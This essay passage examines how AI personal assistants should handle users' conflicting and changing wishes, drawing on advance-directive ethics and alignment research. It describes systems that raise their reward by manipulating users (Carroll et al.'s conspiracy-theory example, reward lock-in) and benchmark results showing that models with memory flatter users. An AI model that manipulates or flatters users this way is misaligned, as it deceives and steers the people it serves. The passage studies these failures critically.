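One supporter, who already gives staff permission to detain them when necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Others described becoming a different person when ill, and some feared that they would kill themselves without treatment. Among the opponents, 40% argued that their thinking during an episode is still valid. One enjoyed being manic and got important things done in that state, and another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." A common practical worry was that people might change their minds while well and forget to update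 the document.

These figures probably don't represent everyone with the condition. Only 5.61% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, counting carers as well as patients, and most of those who gave reasons were white British women. The question also began by telling respondents that some people thought such a statement was a good idea. Respondents presumably answered while fairly well, so the survey mostly records what people think, when well, about binding themselves when ill. It is still good evidence that many people who have experienced both being well and being ill want this protection. Roughly a third of those who gave reasons had been detained under mental health law, so they had first-hand knowledge of involuntary treatment.

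Gergel and colleagues note that most respondents seemed to regard impaired decision-making as the condition for using a directive. The respondents were not asking doctors to prefer their old values whenever they acquired new ones. The same condition would suit an assistant. Samir, the invented user who buys things on impulse late at night, could tell his assistant to hold any purchase made after 11 p.m. until the morning, when he is able to confirm or cancel it. He has been through this many times and can describe it. Ana, however, had never been through the change that her instruction about her daughter was meant to guard against, and her new view in the spring may not be temporary.

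The comparison also fails because a clinician can examine a patient in person and consult colleagues, whereas an assistant might have only a few excited messages about a job. Treatment is also meant to restore the patient's ability to decide for herself. Blocking Ana's application would not do that, and Samir's late purchases don't show that he has lost the capacity to decide. He can reasonably authorise a delay, but the survey doesn't support an assistant refusing to obey him once he has slept on it.

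### When the earlier self will not return

A person with bipolar disorder usually recovers and can say whether the directive was right, but someone with advanced dementia will not. Philosophers disagree about whose wishes should count in that case. Much of the debate concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described in 1991. She read mysteries without following the plot, painted the same picture every day and seemed extremely happy. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed dementia. The question is whether her doctors should treat her if she then catches pneumonia.

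Dworkin distinguished between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are in having enjoyable experiences, such as Margo's pleasure in her painting. Critical interests concern what makes a life good as a whole, and someone may think that years of dementia would spoil her life however pleasant they felt. He argued that Margo could no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so her earlier decision was still her latest judgement on the matter. In his view, her doctors might have other good reasons to treat her, but doing so would violate her autonomy.

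Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people who sign such documents rarely know what living with dementia will be like for them. Many people also don't organise their lives around a grand idea of how their lives should go. Dresser thought it wrong to sacrifice the patient's present interests to a prediction that may have been badly informed. Margo's prediction seems to have been badly informed if she had expected to be miserable.

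Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) questioned the assumption on Dworkin's side that patients like Margo can enjoy or dislike things but can no longer value them. She argued that people can value something without being able to survey their whole lives. One of her examples was a man with Alzheimer's who was proud of taking part in a research project and considered the day centre's games beneath him. He couldn't have organised such a project himself, but he cared about it in a way that went beyond pleasure. Jaworska thought carers should help such patients live by the values they still have, doing the planning they no longer can.

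I find Jaworska's position the most useful for an assistant, because it depends on finding out what the person can still do. A user whose memory is failing might no longer be able to compare care homes or remember last week's decision, yet still care a great deal about going to church on Sundays. Her assistant could arrange her lift to church, and should not cancel it because she had told it at fifty that she was an atheist. Jaworska's argument doesn't settle the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser over what to do for patients who have lost even the capacity to value. No assistant should decide whether to treat a patient's pneumonia.

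Dworkin's argument about dementia doesn't apply to Ana. He gave earlier wishes authority over later ones only when the person could no longer make the kind of judgement that the earlier wishes expressed. In the spring Ana can still think about her life as a whole, and she has had five more months with her daughter to consider. So even this strong defence of earlier wishes gives her assistant no reason to enforce her winter instruction against her current wishes.

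Ana can still ask the assistant for more than a reminder. She might tell it to wait two days before sending an acceptance, which is harder to take back than an application, and to show her what she said in the winter. She should be able to cancel that rule, perhaps with the same two days' notice, so that the assistant never holds the power that the Russian gave his wife. If she reads her old message on Tuesday and still wants to accept on Thursday, the assistant should send the letter.

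## How an assistant changes the conflict it is modelling

By the time Ana decides on Thursday, her assistant may have influenced what she wants. Suppose it stored "Ana wants to move abroad" after the evening in autumn when she talked about promotion, and all winter chose articles and reminders to match. She read about international schools and colleagues who had done well overseas, and hardly anything about writing. When she asks for help with an application in the spring, the assistant records this as further evidence that she wants to move abroad.

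Kirk and colleagues list feedback loops of this kind among the risks of personalisation. A loop can confirm a false picture of the user even if her wishes never change. Suppose Ana opens one in five of the items she sees, whether they are about jobs or writing. If 80 items out of 100 are about jobs and the rest are about writing, she opens 16 about jobs and 4 about writing, and an assistant that counts clicks will infer that she cares four times as much about jobs. Dividing the clicks by the number of items shown on each topic corrects that mistake. But after months of reading about life abroad, Ana may actually want to go more than she did before, and correcting the count would not reverse that change.

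There is some evidence that systems change their users in this way. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing which posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. It also cites research in which recommender systems narrowed what people chose over time without making them more satisfied. But moods and viewing habits are very different from the choice of a career, and these studies were about feeds, not assistants that know a user's hopes.

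### When the user's wishes are part of what the system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. So far this resembles Ana's instruction about her daughter. But suppose the assistant's training rewarded it for Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfied her more than encouraging healthy habits. The assistant then soothes her until she eats badly without guilt. She is satisfied with this outcome, but it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

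Engineers often describe a machine's task with a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation and a fixed reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of them. Each member $R_\theta$ gives the scores a person would give in the cognitive state $\theta$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next then covers the person as well as the world:

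$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability that the world moves from situation $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and the person from state $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$ when the system takes action $a_t$. Carroll and colleagues call the whole model a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It makes explicit that the system can earn a higher score by changing the person who awards it.

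In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the idea and scores the first showing at −100, but that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later one at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to him, two showings cancel out, three total 100 and ten total 800. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. This can happen even if nobody built the system to manipulate people, because Bob's reactions are part of the environment it learns to predict.

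The numbers alone can't justify ignoring the second Bob's scores. The same numbers could describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and most people would be glad that somebody had made him go. As Carroll and colleagues point out, changing the story without changing the mathematics can reverse our opinion of the influence. A developer therefore needs a view about which changes in a person are legitimate, and can't derive that view from the model.

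### Keeping to the first wishes

One way to remove the incentive might be to judge everything by what the user wanted at the start. Alice's assistant would then gain nothing by making her easier to please. But it would keep refusing to order fast food even after she had recovered and thought carefully about how she wanted to eat.

Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and it can lead a system to keep its user from changing. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns, although he might otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, its best strategy is to revive that interest. Asking Bob for his preferences again every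 month may not help, because if the system has kept him in the same state of mind, he will probably give the same answers.

A system that judges outcomes by the user's initial wishes may still change those wishes. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score each day at −10.

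Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose scores count.

| Notion | Whose wishes judge the system's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Favours turning the user into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock those wishes in |
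| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have developed without the system | Can't help the user develop better ones, and may still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, ignoring all later effects | Still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
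| ParetoUD | Those of every state the user could reach | Often allows only inaction |

Recommendation systems that learn from clicks are closest to real-time reward. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers are closer to final reward, which is the easiest to exploit. Under final reward, even a system that plans only one step ahead can raise its score by converting Bob, because the converted Bob gives the score. The privileged reward represents an authoritative self mathematically, and Carroll and colleagues give Yudkowsky's extrapolated wishes as an example.

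Planning over a shorter period is only a partial remedy. It rules out persuasion that works slowly or brings a benefit only much later. But it also leaves out delayed harms, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait even when this drives the user away later.

### Why the cautious criterion favours doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way to allow good influence without first defining it. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Let $\mathbb{E}U_\theta(\pi)$ be the total score that a person in state $\theta$ would expect to give to a way of behaving $\pi$. The system may adopt $\pi$ only if

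$$\mathbb{E}U_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}U_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ means always doing nothing. Among the behaviours that pass, it chooses one that no other passing behaviour could improve on for one state without being worse for another.

This protects Bob, because his original self expects to lose 100 from the first conspiracy theory and gets 0 from inaction. It would probably also let Ana's assistant tell her that the post abroad doesn't cover school fees, since no version of her benefits from being wrong about that. But it could prevent the assistant from showing her a part-time vacancy. If she could ever become so ambitious that she would resent the interruption, that possible Ana could veto it. A possible Ana who cared only for her family could also veto the overseas listings.

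As with rankings that must all agree, adding a state to the model can rule out actions but never permit new ones. Inaction always passes, because the test compares each action with inaction. Even a version of the user that only the system could create has a veto. If a converted Bob would hate reliable news, his objection stops the system from showing it to the actual Bob. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may be the only behaviour that passes, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

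That question is more useful for judging a machine that spreads conspiracies than for judging a personal assistant. If the assistant withdraws, Ana's wishes will still change under the influence of her employer, the recruiter and the other apps on her phone, none of which has to pass the test. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for an assistant. If it answers her question about relocation costs but doesn't mention her daughter, it has chosen what to draw to her attention.

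The mathematics assumes that the system has complete information about the possible reward functions and how they change, which no real assistant has. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because even complete information would not settle whose wishes should count. Their model also cannot directly express a preference about being influenced, such as Ana's wish that nobody talk her out of her novel.

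### Limits on how far an assistant may move its user

*Constructive Alignment* gives such preferences a central place. It accepts that an assistant will change people and asks what limits it should observe. It starts by dividing a person's preferences into four layers. For Ana, these might be:

- **Short-term wants:** the pleasure of looking at job listings over lunch.
- **Instrumental goals:** the post abroad, as a means to promotion.
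- **Identity:** being a novelist.
- **Values:** loyalty to her family.

It also distinguishes what an assistant does from how it presents things. "Do you still want to get ahead?" and "What would you like to do about the offer?" may both lead to the same form, but the first question encourages one answer. The assistant should pursue its best estimate of the person's wellbeing within five limits:

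- **Inner coherence:** the layers should not conflict too much for too long.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not reject the outcome when looking back.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from the course they would have taken under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the assistant should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences.
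- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the assistant is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The inner coherence limit bears most directly on a plural model. Let $D_t$ measure how far the layers disagree at time $t$. The assistant must keep the total within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_t \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The number $\gamma$ is at most 1, and a smaller value gives later conflict less weight. *Constructive Alignment* describes $\varepsilon$ as the amount of disagreement that the system may "induce", but the sum includes all disagreement, whoever caused it. Ana was torn before she had an assistant, and that conflict counts toward $\varepsilon$ too.

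Suppose her disagreement is 0.3 a week, $\gamma$ is 1 and the tolerance for a year is 10. The table compares three ways the year might go.

| What happens | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ana stays torn all year | 52 × 0.3 | 15.6 |
| After 20 weeks she gets a four-day week, and disagreement falls to 0.1 | 20 × 0.3 + 32 × 0.1 | 9.2 |
| The assistant stops mentioning her novel, and after 10 weeks she loses interest in it, so disagreement falls to 0.05 | 10 × 0.3 + 42 × 0.05 | 5.1 |

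Only the first breaks the limit, and the third does best. The formula does not reward the assistant for preserving a wish Ana would have been sorry to lose. With $\gamma$ at 1, lasting ambivalence will eventually exceed any tolerance. A smaller $\gamma$ prevents this, but the formula still favours ending the conflict early by whatever means.

Of the other limits, reflective endorsement probably wouldn't stop the assistant from letting Ana's desire to write her novel fade, because it relies on the preferences she has at the end, when she no longer misses writing. Bounded influence would, if the baseline is a year in which nobody neglected her novel and she still wanted to write it. A four-day week would satisfy both limits because it changes her circumstances without changing her wishes. But if her employer refuses, inner coherence forbids leaving her torn and bounded influence forbids making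 her care less. The assistant can't satisfy both, so the result depends on which limit the developer set more loosely.

There is still a good case for a limit of this kind. Without one, an assistant could serve whichever layer is easiest to please and neglect the others, for example by feeding a user's craving for distraction at the expense of work she cares about. An assistant paid by the hour could even profit from keeping her undecided. Prolonged conflict is also often miserable, and a limit above zero still allows some of it. *Constructive Alignment* also proposes gentler methods than making people forget what they want, such as helping them deliberate or revise a goal that no longer serves its purpose.

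These reasons support limiting how much conflict an assistant adds. The formula could do this by subtracting the disagreement expected under a baseline, as the bounded influence limit already does for changes in preference. An assistant that raised Ana's disagreement from a baseline of 0.3 to 0.4 would then be counted as adding 5.2 points over the year, while one that left it unchanged would add none. The assistant could still help her become less divided if she asked. *Constructive Alignment* presents its formulas as a sketch and leaves open how to measure disagreement, where to set the tolerances and which baseline to use. It suggests that a human tutor may be the right baseline in education.

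### How stored memories change the next answer

Slow changes in a person's wishes are hard to measure. Researchers have made more progress in measuring a quicker effect, the way memories about a user change what an assistant tells them. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models short lists of invented memories, each followed by a question. In 200 cases, the question called for an objective answer, but a memory recorded the user's opinion or self-image, which could lead the model to flatter them. Another 200 tested whether the model would use memories from an unrelated part of the user's life, and 100 tested whether it used memories that would help. Each model answered the questions in the first two groups three times, and failed a case if a judge model found fault with any of the three answers.

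| Model | Flattered the user | Used irrelevant memories | Failed to make full use of helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 4% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 59.5% | 4% |
| Median of all 18 | 97.8% | 53% | 16.5% |

These figures don't show how often assistants flatter users in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find questions that made models fail, and counted one bad answer in three as a failure. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But flattery fell substantially without the memories, so they clearly matter. The failure rate was slightly higher when a question invited the model to confirm the user's idea of who they are (94.9%) than when it involved the user's other beliefs (92.4%) or claimed expertise (92.0%).

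*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of adding memory to a model, using 1,700 questions based on the conversation histories of 20 speakers. Every combination of model and memory method scored lower than the same model without memory, by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of that drop was inevitable, because a model with no memories can't bring them up needlessly. On moral and social dilemmas, where the results are more informative, GPT-4o-mini scored 83.4 out of 100 without memory for not simply taking the user's side, and between 43.4 and 51.0 with memory.

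More elaborate memory systems tended to do worse than simple retrieval, although one of them, MemOS, recalled facts far better in a separate test. Memory also made answers to different questions more alike. If Ana asks about holidays, exercise and a present for her father, and every answer mentions her career, the repetition could make a passing interest grow.

Both benchmarks use invented material and rely mostly on language models as judges. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people instead compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on the person's real memories.

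| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers picked pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so the table doesn't describe ordinary conversations. It does show that people often dislike heavy personalisation, even when the facts about them come from their own histories. Automatic judges chose the answers with memory much more often than users did, so a company that trained its assistant on these judges' choices could end up with one that talks about its users more than they want. The users' choices aren't a perfect standard either, since people may enjoy being flattered.

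### Risks of a plural profile, and some safeguards

An assistant that stores several of a user's priorities can still flatter them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that an assistant can seem balanced across all its users while agreeing with each of them in turn. The paper is about disagreement between people, but the same could happen with one person's conflicting priorities. The assistant might tell Ana on Monday that ambition suits her and on Sunday that family comes first. Her profile would contain both priorities, but the assistant would never raise either as an objection to the other.

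Vishwarupe and colleagues want assistants to point out a conflict of values when a user voices only one side, and to change position in response to reasons rather than pressure. In a small trial of two models, both tended to move towards the user's view and did poorly at giving principled reasons for the change.

A plural profile could also be very useful to someone selling something. Kirk and colleagues warn that personalised models could steer people towards a brand or a political view. In Ana's table of scores, the post abroad, her present job and part-time work each come first on one priority. A recruiter with access to the table could recommend any of them by appealing to something she cares about, without lying. An assistant whose maker earned a commission could do the same, and could choose the evening when she was most likely to agree.

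Separating the profile by context would limit this. A travel company needs Ana's dates and budget, but it doesn't need to know that she feels guilty about her daughter. Researchers have tested related filters, but only for reducing flattery and the use of irrelevant memories, not for protecting users from a seller. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a second model select the memories, use of irrelevant ones fell from 50% to 31%, but flattery hardly changed. A strict filter based on similarity of wording and meaning cut flattery from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Careful instructions about relevance gave a better balance but didn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues also found that the methods that most reduced needless personalisation often made the assistant worse at using what it knew.

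Ana's assistant still needs access to all the contexts it hides from others. When it recommends something for the sake of one priority, it should tell her how the choice would harm her other priorities. If it suggests the post abroad for her career, it should mention the school run in the same message. This would make one-sided appeals easier to notice, but nobody has shown that it would make them less effective.

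Naming the different sides of a user is also risky. If the assistant files Ana's evening of talk about promotion under "Ambitious Ana", what may have been the effect of one good meeting will look like part of her character. Later messages addressed to Ambitious Ana may then help to make it true. Kirk and colleagues describe a similar risk of reducing people to simplified categories, and think it is greater when a system infers traits than when users state them.

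The assistant could instead record "talked about promotion for an hour on 4 November, after a good review", and add a general priority only when evidence from other weeks and settings supports it. It should keep the dated evidence for each priority, so Ana can see whether the priority is based on three years or one evening. Zhou and colleagues' ChronoProfiler already stores dates, but no one has tested whether dates stop an assistant from treating a mood as the user's real self.

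Describing a user as several selves can also let her blame one of them for what she did. If Ana misses her daughter's concert for a late meeting, she might say that her career self agreed to the meeting. But Ana agreed to it, whichever priority moved her, and she owes her daughter an apology. The profile should therefore describe priorities as things Ana cares about, not as characters who act for her. It should also record who made each decision and what Ana knew at the time. The entry "Ana accepted the meeting after a reminder about the concert" leaves less room for excuses than "career priority selected". Recording who decided also prevents the assistant's maker from blaming Ana for a meeting that the assistant accepted without asking her.

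Ana can check any of this only if she can read and correct the entries. Kirk and colleagues count control over how a model behaves with personal data among the main benefits of personalisation, but they warn that people poorly served by a system's defaults may have to do the most work to adapt it. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could edit their profiles before the comparisons began, but the study didn't test whether editing improved the answers or protected anyone from manipulation.

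Letting a user edit the record of her conflicting wishes also carries a risk, because her mood at the time can affect what she changes. On the night she wants to accept the post, Ana could delete every line about her daughter. The assistant can tell her what those lines contain and offer to hide them for a week instead. If she still wants them gone, it should delete them, because a record she can't erase would give whoever owns it more power over her than any of those wishes has.
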